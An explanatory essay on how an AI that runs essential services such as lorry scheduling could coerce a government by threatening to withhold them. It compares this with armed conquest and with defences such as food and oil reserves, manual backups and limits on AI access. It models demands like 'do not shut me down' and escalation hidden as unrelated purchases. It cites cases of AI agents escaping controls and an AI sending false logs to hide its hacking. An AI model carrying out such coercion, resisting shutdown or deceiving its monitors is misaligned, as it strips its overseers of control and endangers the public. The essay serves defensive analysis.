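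Chinese courts present their blacklist of debtors as a way to enforce judgments against people who hide their money. Human Rights Watch has criticised it as arbitrary, citing the lawyer Li Xiaolin, who found that he could not buy a plane ticket because a court had judged his written apology "insincere". He could not know in advance what the court would accept as sincere. The cutoff is mild, because debtors can still take ordinary trains.

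### How often UN targeted sanctions have worked

The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, an international group of scholars and practitioners, studied UN sanctions from 1991 to 2013. The group divided 23 sanctions programmes into 63 episodes; a new episode began when the measures or their purpose changed substantially. For each episode, it judged whether the sanctions coerced targets into changing their behaviour, constrained what they could do, or signalled disapproval of their conduct.

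For each purpose, the researchers scored the outcome from 1 to 5 and the contribution of the sanctions from 0 to 5. They counted the sanctions as effective if the outcome scored at least 4 and the contribution at least 3. By this standard, UN sanctions were effective at coercing their targets about 10% of the time, at constraining them about 28% and at signalling about 27%. The scores are expert judgements, and nearly every episode also involved diplomacy, peacekeeping or force.

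The 10% figure is a poor estimate for the cutoffs described here. The study's targeted measures include arms embargoes and bans on exports such as diamonds, as well as asset freezes and travel bans on named people. A militia leader with cash and loyal suppliers loses much less from a frozen foreign account than Hohler lost when her cards stopped working. The UN also often asked such people to give up a war or their hold on power, whereas China asked most debtors for money.

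### Is targeting the more dangerous form?

Targeting individuals costs the controller little revenue. In the city of one million, the AI would keep 999,000 paying customers, most of whom could tell themselves that the trouble didn't concern them. It could maintain the threat for years, long after cutting off everyone would have forced the city to give in or find another payment system.

The main reply is that targeting needs surveillance and the cooperation of many institutions, any of which could refuse. Washington needed banks, card networks, hotel-booking sites and software companies to exclude the judges, but they cooperated readily, and some European banks did more than the law required. A bank gains little from keeping one judge as a customer and could lose its American business if it does. European law could forbid such compliance, but the EU had not applied its blocking rules to these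 sanctions when they spread to the whole court.

Identifying the targets is a stronger obstacle. Washington could choose which judges to punish because the court publishes their decisions, and Chinese courts already know who has lost a case. Finding a thousand organisers who avoid phones and pay in cash is much harder. An AI that ran payments and communications would have far more information about them and would need cooperation from fewer institutions.

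For a single large concession, such as handing over the power stations, the collective threat is probably still more dangerous, because it puts pressure on the government directly and needs no list of names. Targeting individuals is more dangerous afterwards, when the controller needs millions of people to keep obeying. It could also be used on the government itself. If the regional parliament voted by name on the handover, the AI could threaten each member who voted against it. It could not do this if the ballot were secret.

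## What withholding requires compared with armed conquest

An AI that wanted the region's power stations could also try to seize them. It wouldn't need a vote in parliament, but it would need robots or human fighters to take the stations, and more to stop the government from retaking them. An AI that threatens to stop the lorries needs no fighters, as long as people can't get the lorries moving without it before the food runs out.

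### Karnofsky's argument for conquest

Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argued that AIs could overpower humanity even if none of them was more capable than a skilled person, because there could be so many of them. Training an AI takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky assumed that the first AI able to do any remote worker's job would need 10^30 calculations to train and 10^14 a second to run. The computing power that trained it could then supply

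10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of work ≈ 317 million years

That is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each, a number equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money and rent more computers.

The AIs in Karnofsky's account first need an "AI headquarters", property where they can run servers and factories undisturbed, because people could otherwise switch off the servers. They recruit people to buy or rent it for them, using deception, threats or the promise of good treatment later. From there they develop weapons, build robots and break into other computers until they can defeat everyone else. In the meantime most of the AIs behave well, just as rebels avoid hopeless attacks on a government until enough of them can rise together.

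The number of copies is uncertain because the scenario relies on computing becoming much cheaper. At 2021 prices, roughly $1 for 10^17 calculations, the training alone would have cost $10 trillion. Copies can write software as fast as their computers run, but new weapons and robots also require prototypes, tests and parts from suppliers. Governments might intervene before this work is finished, since they would see such an AI as a military asset and compete to control it. Intervention could also help the AI, because a government that moved the research to a guarded site with its own power supply would be providing much of the AI's headquarters.

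*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets a demanding standard for such arguments by requiring separate evidence for each step from a first failure to a permanent catastrophe. Karnofsky's arithmetic supports the claim that there could be very many AIs, but it provides little evidence about whether they could arm themselves unnoticed, and Karnofsky called the detailed scenarios speculative. Sienicki and Sienicki apply the same standard to dependence, arguing that handing authority to AI does not permanently disempower people while they can still make the decisions, replace the system and change the arrangement.

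### The two routes compared

| Requirement | Armed conquest | Withholding a service |
|---|---|---|
| Access to systems | Must break into systems that nobody gave it | Already has access, because people gave it the work |
| Weapons and robots | Enough to defeat armies and police | None |
| Territory | A safe headquarters, then everything it conquers | None, though its servers have to be somewhere |
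| Keeping people from retaking the systems | Must defend every important site | Retaking them must not restore the service in time |
| Power and repairs | Its own supply, once people stop cooperating | Can keep using people's supply if they give in |
| Monitoring compliance | Must watch or confine the people it defeats | Easy for computers or money, hard for an army |
| Believable restraint | Helps to obtain a surrender | Essential |
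| Cooperation | Enough AIs and human allies to outfight the rest | Nearly everyone and everything able to run the service must refuse |

The first five requirements are easier to meet by withholding services than by armed conquest. Believable restraint is harder to achieve, and cooperation often is too. Whether monitoring is easier or harder depends on the demand.

The scheduling AI already has the access it needs to withhold its service, because scheduling is its job, whereas an AI attempting armed conquest may have to break into systems. AI agents did get into systems without permission in 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during an internal test of its hacking ability. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports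 that agents escaped their intended controls and worked together to compromise the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An intruder can lose its access as soon as the owner notices, but the hauliers would lose their schedules if they took away the scheduling AI's access.

The two routes can also overlap. Karnofsky suggested that AIs might use threats to get cooperation from political leaders or the heads of companies that run many AIs. An AI could threaten a cutoff for this purpose, then use the concessions to prepare for conquest.

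### Power, repairs and human hands

An AI that drove people out of the power stations would have to run them itself. Robots are improving quickly, but they are not close to maintaining a power grid on their own.

Repairs take many steps, so small failure rates compound. A robot that completes each step 96% of the time and can't correct its mistakes will finish only 44% of 20-step repairs. A robot that noticed a mistake and tried again would do much better, but a mistake in a live substation might destroy the equipment or the robot.

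Without human workers, most grids would probably fail within days or weeks. An AI could in principle survive that on a much smaller scale. It might start with one computer, some off-grid solar panels and two remote-controlled robots, then scavenge chips and panels from empty buildings and build more robots. Solar panels can last 30 years, so it would have time to do this. But people would already have to be gone or powerless, because otherwise they could unplug it.

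Coercion avoids much of this difficulty because it leaves the workers in place. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI could rely on human infrastructure for as long as it took to develop something better. A scheduling AI that got its way without cutting off service would damage nothing, whereas an army that shelled the power stations would damage its own electricity supply.

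People can also withhold what the AI depends on, by refusing to repair its servers, deliver diesel to its generators or keep its data centre connected to the grid. In a hypothetical case, the data centre has three days of diesel and the region has six days of food. If the lorries stop at noon on Friday and grid workers disconnect the data centre immediately, it loses power on Monday, when the region still has three days of food. But the lorries aren't running, and the food will run out before the dispatch offices are rebuilt.

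The AI would lose far more than the region would in this exchange, because it might never run again. A government that knew this could reasonably doubt the threat, unless the AI had copies elsewhere or cared little about its own survival. The threat would also be more believable if the AI expected the government to shut it down anyway, since it would then have nothing to lose by stopping the lorries.

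### Retaking the systems by force

Police could probably seize an undefended data centre in an afternoon. How much that helps depends on whether people can do the work without the AI. If an AI had locked the engineers out of a power station, they could follow the police back in and run the turbines by hand, provided they still knew how. But the region's lorries depend on schedules the AI writes, and police who captured its servers would still need someone to write them.

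The records on those servers might still help. A list of which shops needed what, and which drivers usually went there, could cut the rebuilding from 14 days to 10, leaving the region without food for four days instead of eight. An AI that expected a raid could encrypt or delete the records first, as ransomware gangs do, without weapons.

Seizing the site could be worthwhile even if it fed nobody that week, because it could prevent a second demand. If the AI has no copies elsewhere, a government that retakes the site goes through the worst of the shortage only once. The chief advantage of withholding over conquest is therefore temporary. Withholding works only if reserves run out before people can organise a replacement, whereas a successful conqueror can keep them from ever organising one.

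### Switching off the AI

Cutting the AI's electricity would avoid a raid, but it may be harder than it sounds. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could stop an escaped AI this way quickly within the law.

They treat a power cut as the last of six responses, because it is the costliest and least precise:

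1. The developer or the company using the AI detects the problem.
2. They disconnect it from networks and cancel its passwords.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data centre's operator shuts down the building.
5. The authorities force telecoms companies to disconnect it.
6. The authorities or the utility cut off the electricity.

Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which the first three fail. A medium-sized firm licenses an advanced model, adapts it for hacking and runs it on rented machines. The model's developer has no control over the adapted version. Over several weeks, the AI breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments it calls consulting fees. It also sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

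To shut down the AI, officials would first have to find the machines running it. Running a model takes much less computing than training it, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts, which takes time. Even cutting the grid connection might not stop the AI, because on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues also note that a capable AI could persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would otherwise order the shutdown.

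They deliberately chose a moderately dangerous AI, and accept that officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency. A government with two million hungry people would probably not wait for a court ruling. The finding therefore matters most earlier, when the AI has asked for something small and officials still disagree about whether it is dangerous.

A developer can act much faster on its own machines. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. The system covers all the company's research workloads that run models, and their output also stops if the system fails.

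This doesn't contradict the Brown paper. The 35 seconds apply to the third response on the list, on machines that OpenAI controls. Colgan and colleagues consider what happens when that response is unavailable. The 35 seconds also start only once somebody has decided to intervene. Olivier (2026) reports in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* that an earlier alert at OpenAI had not led to the expected stop.

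OpenAI wants to remove some of that delay with what it calls "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios. An automatic shutdown would leave an AI fewer people to threaten. But a false alarm would do more harm in the scheduling system, where it would stop the region's lorries, than in a research laboratory, where it would waste some computing time. A company that ran essential services might therefore make its alarms less sensitive, or require a person to approve each shutdown, and the AI could then try to coerce that person.

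### Agreeing to a shutdown

The MIRI essay on the handover of control argues that agreement is a bigger obstacle to a shutdown than engineering. In its hypothetical case, a small team discovers a threat to humanity that people can remove by turning off the internet for three days. No authority exists that all the major powers would trust, so opponents would dispute the danger and block the shutdown. The essay also gives a historical example. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the American government considered cutting off all electricity for two minutes as a tribute. Critics warned of lost production and lives, and President Hoover settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights.

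The essay overstates the difficulty of responding quickly to an advanced AI when it calls this "realistically impossible". A tribute to a dead inventor is a poor test of what people would do to save themselves. In 2020 many governments closed schools, shops and borders within weeks of recognising the danger from Covid-19, despite disagreeing about a great deal. In June 2026 a single American order led Anthropic to disable two of its most advanced models worldwide on the same day.

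But few customers depended on those two models yet. The essay argues more convincingly that shutting down AI does more harm as people come to rely on it. Suppose a hospital saves 100 patients a week, and 200 after it adopts AI. Taking the AI away would return the hospital to a standard that everyone recently accepted, yet it would look like killing 100 patients a week. An AI in that position would be hard to shut down even if it never threatened anyone.

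Some proposed responses to an AI that has spread around the world would themselves stop essential services. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers shutting down the global internet and setting off a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere to create an electromagnetic pulse that could disable electronics. Either would stop many payments and deliveries. A government threatened with a food cutoff would gain little from a response that caused the same cutoff, unless it was trying to prevent something worse.

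### Rival AIs and human controllers

An AI trying to conquer the world could succeed with some AIs against it if it had enough others on its side, but an AI withholding a service can fail if even one rival is willing and able to do the work. Karnofsky argued that competing AIs wouldn't keep each other in check if they shared goals that differed from people's and coordinated with each other. This condition is stricter for withholding than for conquest.

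Suppose ten AI systems could each schedule the region's lorries, and each has a 90% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten refuse is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If all ten are copies of one model and always decide alike, the chance is 90%. The number of different models therefore matters more than the number of copies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that a handful of companies might each run a million copies of one to three leading models, leaving about ten "minds" to decide almost everything. Today's copies don't all work in harmony, according to *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, though companies already run groups of agents together on difficult tasks.

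A rival would also need the hauliers' data, a connection to their systems and enough computers. If setting up the replacement service took four days, the region's six days of food would last until it was running. But the region would then depend on the rival, which could make demands of its own. The government would be safer if it used the rival to keep the lorries moving while the hauliers rebuilt their own offices.

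A person or company could use an AI for the same kind of coercion, and would have some advantages. A company can own data centres, hire technicians and sue anyone who interferes. If it developed the AI itself, it would not need to hide its plans from the developer. A fast shutdown system could also help the company, because anyone who can stop a model within seconds can threaten to cut off customers who depend on it.

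A company's directors are easier to find than an AI's copies, and they can be arrested. If the AI itself is not trying to withhold the service, it may keep scheduling lorries for whoever takes over the company. A foreign government's officials would be harder to arrest. Kokotajlo said that security experts at leading AI companies assumed the Chinese Communist Party had probably penetrated those companies. But to withhold a service, a government would need to control the running service or the machines it runs on, and stealing a copy of the model would not be enough.

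### From "do not shut me down" to "hand over the armed forces"

The capability needed for withholding depends heavily on the demand. The table uses the inequality for compliance, with an 80% chance of a cutoff if the government refuses. All the numbers are invented, and they exclude losses from later demands.

| Demand | Cost of complying | Chance of a cutoff after complying | Threatened harm must exceed |
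|---|---|---|---|
| "Do not shut me down" | 7 | 10% | 10 |
| "Give me more computing power" | 28 | 10% | 40 |
| "Hand over the armed forces" | 90 | 50% | 300 |

The first demand is a form of deterrence. The government can comply by doing nothing, and the AI can easily tell whether it is still running. If nobody can replace the AI, shutting it down also carries out the threat, so the government has no reason to think the AI is bluffing. The loss of 7 from leaving the AI running assumes that the AI seems mostly harmless. A government that knew the AI was planning a conquest would expect a much larger loss.

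A demand for more computing power is compellent but fairly easy to accept, since computers can be handed over in portions and the AI can count them. A government could also call the concession an investment in better service. But the AI could use the machines to run more copies of itself or take on more services, either of which would strengthen its next threat.

Handing over the armed forces would remove the government's last means of enforcing the bargain. The table therefore uses a higher chance of a cutoff after the government complies, 50%, and the required harm rises to 300. The AI would also struggle to check that it had received everything, because officers could hide weapons or refuse its orders. It would need people or robots to carry out those orders, so it would still need much of what armed conquest requires.

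An AI that could never win the third demand in one step might still win it in stages. Suppose it can threaten harm of 50, which is enough to win the first two demands but far less than the third requires. It asks for computing power, uses it to take over the region's payments as well, and can then threaten harm of 150. Next it asks to schedule the army's fuel deliveries, then its repairs, then its communications. If granting each request means a loss of 30 for the government and leaves a 10% chance of a cutoff, the AI needs to threaten harm of only about 43 each time.

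By then the army can't move or communicate without the AI. Formal command is therefore worth less to the government, which might lose 30 instead of 90 by giving it up. Even with a 50% chance of a cutoff afterwards, the threatened harm now has to exceed only 100. The AI can threaten 150, so it would gain control of the army without having to defeat it.

A government that foresaw the whole sequence would expect a total loss of 148, not 28, and would refuse the request for computing power. The AI would do better if the steps looked unrelated, for instance if different ministries approved them over several years as ordinary purchases. It might not need to threaten anyone until the last step.

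## Reserves, manual operation and other defences

The regional government would have less to fear from the AI if it could feed people for longer without deliveries, or get the lorries moving again sooner. It could also stop any one AI from controlling so much, or commit in advance to refusing demands. Countries already do versions of all four, mostly to prepare for wars, storms and accidents.

### What eleven more days of food would change

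Suppose, using invented numbers, that the hauliers need 10 days to replace the AI and the region has three days of food, so a cutoff would leave it without food for seven days. A cutoff does 10 units of harm through general disruption, plus 15 for each day without food. Complying does 30 units of harm but lowers the chance of a cutoff from 80% to 10%, and the AI makes no later demands. The government then gives in if 0.7 times the harm from a cutoff is more than 30.

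| Days of food | Unprotected days | Harm from a cutoff | 0.7 × harm | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 115 | 80.5 | Complies |
| 7 | 3 | 55 | 38.5 | Complies |
| 8 | 2 | 40 | 28 | Refuses |
| 14 | 0 | 10 | 7 | Refuses |

The first four extra days of food would spare people a lot of hunger, but the government would still give in. The fifth would lead it to refuse, and the other six would protect it against delays in replacing the AI. If replacement took 14 days instead of 10, a region with eight days of food would have to comply, while one with 14 days could still refuse. Cutting the replacement time from 10 days to five would achieve as much as adding five days of food.

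If the AI knew about the 14-day reserve, it would also have less reason to stop the lorries, because it would lose its fees and still not get the power stations. But filling the warehouses takes time, and the AI schedules the lorries that fill them, so it could make its demand while the stock was still small. The safest time to build a reserve is therefore before the region depends on the AI.

### Oil and gas

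The International Energy Agency has the largest system of shared reserves. Each member has to hold oil equal to at least 90 days of its net imports, according to the IEA's *Oil security and emergency response*. A country that uses 1 million barrels a day and produces 400,000 of them must hold 54 million barrels. That would last 90 days if its imports stopped, but only 54 days if its own wells stopped too. Canada, Mexico and Norway are exempt because they export more oil than they import. The United States government owns its emergency stocks, while Britain requires oil companies to hold them.

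The members have released stocks together six times. After Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, they agreed on 11 March 2026 to release 400 million barrels, equal to 20 days of the strait's pre-war traffic. By 15 October they had released about 330 million, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026). That is about 1.5 million barrels a day, less than a tenth of that traffic, so the reserves eased the shortage but fell far short of replacing the lost oil.

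Governments still held about 1.1 billion barrels of oil in October, but they may not be able to use all of it. Occhino (2026) reports in *The IEA wants to empty its oil reserves faster* that the American reserve had fallen to 284 million barrels, its lowest level since 1982, and that the energy secretary had warned that emptying it too far could damage the salt caverns that hold the oil.

Much of the reserve was also crude oil, but by then the worst shortage was of diesel, partly because the wars in Iran and Ukraine had damaged refineries. The Americas had pledged only crude, which must be refined before lorries can use it, whereas 68% of the oil Europe had pledged was refined products (IEA, 2026). Refined products cost more to store, but the EU requires its members to keep at least a third of their stocks in that form.

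The EU has loosened its gas storage rules since the 2022 crisis. The original law required storage to be 90% full by 1 November each year. Under the 2025 amendment, countries can reach 90% between 1 October and 1 December, according to the European Commission. The text published by the European Union lets them miss the target by up to ten percentage points, and the Commission can allow five more if market conditions stay bad. Together these exceptions could lower the target to 75%, the level of EU storage on 1 December 2025, according to Argus' *EU gas stocks at four-year low on 1 December* (2025).

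EU gas storage was only 60.8% full by mid-August 2026, lower than on the same date in any of the previous five years, according to S&P Global's *EU gas storage passes 60% full but still lags recent years* (2026). Traders had good reason not to fill it, because gas for prompt delivery cost more than €68 per megawatt-hour and prices for winter delivery were too low to cover the cost of buying and storing gas, according to Aris's *High gas prices prevent European traders from filling empty tanks* (2026). A strict storage target would have forced them to buy anyway and pushed the price up further, but a flexible one lets reserves shrink just when supplies are least secure. Italy avoids this problem by guaranteeing a profit to companies that store gas (Center on Global Energy Policy, 2026).

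### Grain, medicine and the kitchen cupboard

Few countries hold food reserves as large as Finland's. The Finnish government aims to store enough grain for nine months of normal consumption, and requires drug companies, importers and hospitals to hold three to ten months' supply of many medicines. A fee on energy pays for the public stocks. Switzerland makes private companies hold three to four months' supply of staples such as rice, sugar, cereals and cooking oil. The companies pass on the cost, little more than ten francs per resident a year, in their prices.

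In March 2025 the European Commission urged every household to keep enough supplies for 72 hours. Sweden recommends a week and Germany ten days. Food already at home doesn't depend on deliveries, but poor households may not be able to afford a spare week of groceries.

### Full warehouses and empty shops

Britain had plenty of fuel in September 2021, but it was short of tanker drivers. News of a few closed filling stations set off panic buying, and within days as many as two-thirds of the country's independent stations had run dry. The army began driving tankers in early October. Emergency stocks were of little use because the problem was getting fuel from the depots to the pumps.

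The region could have the same problem. If its 11 extra days of food were stored in central warehouses and only the AI could send out the lorries, people would still run out after three days.

However, preventing that might not take many lorries. Two million people each eating 1.5 kilograms of food a day need 3,000 tonnes, or 150 full loads of 20 tonnes. Refilling the warehouses might take another 150. Ten human dispatchers who could each plan 40 trips a day could manage these 300 trips. The AI normally plans 3,000, but most of those carry other goods or small, frequent deliveries. People would eat a lot of rice and tinned beans, and some would have to walk further to get them. The dispatchers would also need drivers, diesel and a list of what each warehouse held.

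A plan like this requires someone to decide beforehand what people can do without. PCAST, a council of scientists that advises the American president, proposed that the government set "minimum viable delivery objectives" for essential services. For the region, the objective might be to deliver 3,000 tonnes of plain food a day on fixed routes, with a paper copy of the routes in every depot.

### Restarting a dead grid

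Most power stations need electricity to start, because they have to run pumps, fans and control systems before they generate anything. After a total blackout, engineers carry out a black start, beginning with the few stations that can start without outside power, such as hydroelectric plants or gas turbines with diesel generators. They use the first station to energise a line to the next one, and reconnect customers in small blocks so that demand never jumps far ahead of supply. This creates separately powered areas, called islands. Once several islands are stable, engineers match their frequencies and join them together.

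When the Iberian grid collapsed in 2025, Portugal had only two power stations under contract to restart the grid after a total shutdown. It later arranged for two more. In Great Britain, a standard that takes full effect on 31 December 2026 requires the system operator to be able to restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours and all demand within five days.

Restarting a power grid is harder if someone is trying to stop it. In November 2018 the American defence research agency DARPA had engineers try to restart a blacked-out grid on Plum Island, off New York, while a team of hackers attacked it. The hackers knocked out power that the engineers had restored, and the exercise took days. A controller with access to the grid could interfere in the same way.

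In December 2015, hackers took over the controls of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, switched the equipment to manual and closed the circuit breakers by hand. Most customers had power again within six hours, though the companies worked without some of their automatic controls for months. The crews could restore power this way because the substations still had manual switches and they knew how to use them.

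### Working without computers

Something similar to the lorry scheduler's case happened to the shipping company Maersk in 2017, when malicious software called NotPetya wiped its computers. Staff booked and tracked containers by phone, on paper and over WhatsApp for about ten days while the company rebuilt its network. Its chairman said that volumes fell by only 20%. Maersk was also lucky to recover the central record of its network from a single machine in Ghana, which had survived because a local power cut had taken it offline.

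The Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro also went back to paper after a ransomware attack in March 2019. At some plants, retired workers returned to show their successors how to run the machines the old way.

Supermarkets are less able to improvise. In July 2021 an attack on a software supplier disabled the tills of the Swedish chain Coop. Even customers with cash could not buy anything, and Coop had to close most of its 800 shops for a day or longer.

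Sweden has since tried to make payments less fragile, because only about one shop purchase in ten there uses cash. The central bank agreed with banks, card companies and retailers on a target date of 1 July 2026 for letting customers buy food, medicine and fuel by card during a communications failure of up to seven days. The card's chip approves the purchase, and the terminal stores the record and sends it to the bank later. The bank can't check the customer's balance in the meantime, so someone has to accept the risk of unpaid purchases. Unlike cash, this system also needs power for the terminal.

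### How unused skills decay

In the spring of 2020, American states had to bring programmers out of retirement to keep their unemployment benefit systems running. The systems used COBOL, a programming language that few younger people had learned because it had seemed obsolete for decades. In *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, Price (2026) expects similar shortages of skilled workers in other essential jobs if people believe that AI is about to take over those jobs.

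People who stay in the job lose some skills too. In a 2014 experiment, the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less automation than usual. Most could still handle the aircraft well. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, and dispatching lorries consists almost entirely of mental tasks.

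A study published in 2025 also provides some direct evidence about AI. After doctors at four Polish clinics began using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies, they found growths in 22% of patients when working without it, compared with 28% before AI was introduced. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall.

Price proposes that governments support a reserve of critical workers through training and programmes that preserve knowledge. The reserve would have to practise. For example, a region could run its deliveries manually one day a month, which would be inefficient but would show how many trips its dispatchers could still plan.

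### Limits on what one AI controls

Stix and colleagues propose limiting an AI's deployment context (the job and its setting), its affordances (what it can reach) and its permissions (what it may do without asking). They recommend this partly because nobody can yet reliably measure an AI's goals, but its operator can decide what to connect it to.

| Limit | Question for the operator | Possible answer for the scheduling AI |
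|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | Are the stakes high, and could a failure spread? | It schedules some of the hauliers, never all of them |
| Affordances | Does the job need this connection, and what else could the AI do with it? | It can read orders and stock levels but can't reach payments or power stations |
| Permissions | What is the least authority that would do? | It can write schedules but can't delete records or lock out dispatchers |

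Narrow affordances and permissions would make it harder for the AI to expand from deliveries into payments and power, or to sabotage its replacement. They would do little about the original threat, because an AI needs no permission to stop working. Only the limit on deployment context addresses that threat, by ensuring that other people or systems can still do the job. Stix and colleagues also warn that future AIs might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more access, and that economic pressure will encourage operators to do the same.

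In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton and colleagues take established practices for introducing risky technology and apply them to AI in critical infrastructure. They want federal and state governments and companies to carry out their recommendations now. They argue that the current boom in AI investment can cover the cost of safeguards, while changing course later could be prohibitively expensive. The security problems that arose after utilities went online support their case, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, draws on the same history.

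### A second supplier and a better contract

Suppose the region hires a second scheduling company, and each company is down on 1% of days. If their failures are independent, both will be down on the same day about once in 27 years. If they rent computers from the same cloud provider, and it fails on 0.5% of days, the region will lose both on nearly two days a year. Whoever controls the cloud provider could also stop both on purpose.

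Customers may not know that their suppliers rely on the same infrastructure. On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted banking apps in Britain. Few countries can avoid such dependence by building everything themselves, and Brookings (2026) calls complete independence in AI "structurally infeasible for almost any country". The number of suppliers could also fall. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that dominant firms could absorb their rivals if the AI boom ends badly.

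Contracts can make switching easier. The EU Data Act requires cloud providers to help customers leave, normally within a transition period of 30 days. That helps a customer who is unhappy with the price, but it is much too slow for a region with three days of food. EU financial firms must also have tested plans for leaving their technology suppliers. Internet Policy Review notes that a transfer may still need encryption keys, licences, staff and money that the contract doesn't provide. When the data-centre company Cyxtera went into bankruptcy proceedings in 2023, it kept running because lenders committed up to $200 million.

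A supplier's promise of help offers little protection if the supplier is making the threat. The region would be better protected if it already held the keys, a daily copy of the data and a working copy of the software on its own machines.

### Agreeing to refuse

In 2023 about 40 governments pledged not to pay ransoms to cybercriminals, and in July 2025 Britain announced plans to ban public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying. A ban increases the loss from complying, because officials who give in break the law. In the worked example, raising this loss from 30 to 90 would make even the government with three days of food refuse. If the AI knew that, it might not make the demand.

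A law could ban the government from giving in to an AI that withholds essential services, but keeping to the ban could mean letting people go hungry for a week, and parliament can repeal a law within a day. The AI might reasonably expect it to do so. A ban is therefore more believable in a region that also has food reserves and human dispatchers.

Governments can also agree to share the harm. When the IEA's members release oil together, each contributes in proportion to its consumption, so an exporter that cut off one of them would face the reserves of all 32. Under a law in force since December 2023, the EU can retaliate with tariffs and other restrictions when a foreign government uses trade to coerce a member. Neighbouring regions could promise to lend each other dispatchers and lorries, though this would fail if the same AI ran deliveries in every region.

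### Why backups disappear

Backups cost money every year and may never be needed. In an earlier example, the hauliers needed 75 dispatchers to plan every trip without the AI but kept only ten. Keeping the other 65 at €50,000 each would cost €3.25 million a year, or about €1.60 per resident. Buying eleven extra days of food at €5 per person a day would cost €110 million, before storage. On these invented figures, keeping the dispatchers is much cheaper than stockpiling the food, and it would cut the replacement time to almost nothing if they stayed in practice.

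The hauliers would still be tempted to dismiss their spare dispatchers. A firm that keeps 13 of them pays €650,000 a year that its competitors save, while the whole region gets the protection. Oil importers would be similarly tempted to hold too little oil in reserve, so many countries require each importer to hold stocks in proportion to its sales. Requiring every haulier to employ dispatchers in proportion to its trips would work the same way, although firms from outside the region might undercut them.

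Backups can also come to depend on the system they are meant to replace. Emergency staff may need the AI to find drivers' phone numbers or order diesel for the generators, and the only convincing test for this dependence is to switch the AI off and see what stops working. The IEA has run emergency exercises since 2002, but one of the two parts tests communications entirely by email, so it reveals little about what would happen if email failed. *When banking AI meets cloud failure* (Sandle, 2026) describes a related problem for banks, whose AI has to stay under control even when the infrastructure around it breaks.

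Some services will eventually fail that test however much people practise. In the densest automated warehouses, robots fetch goods from stacks of crates with no aisles between them, so staff can't walk in and pick up the food. The backup then has to be another automated system, such as a conventional routing and stock program that the hauliers run on their own computers. It would do the job less well than the AI but would not make demands.
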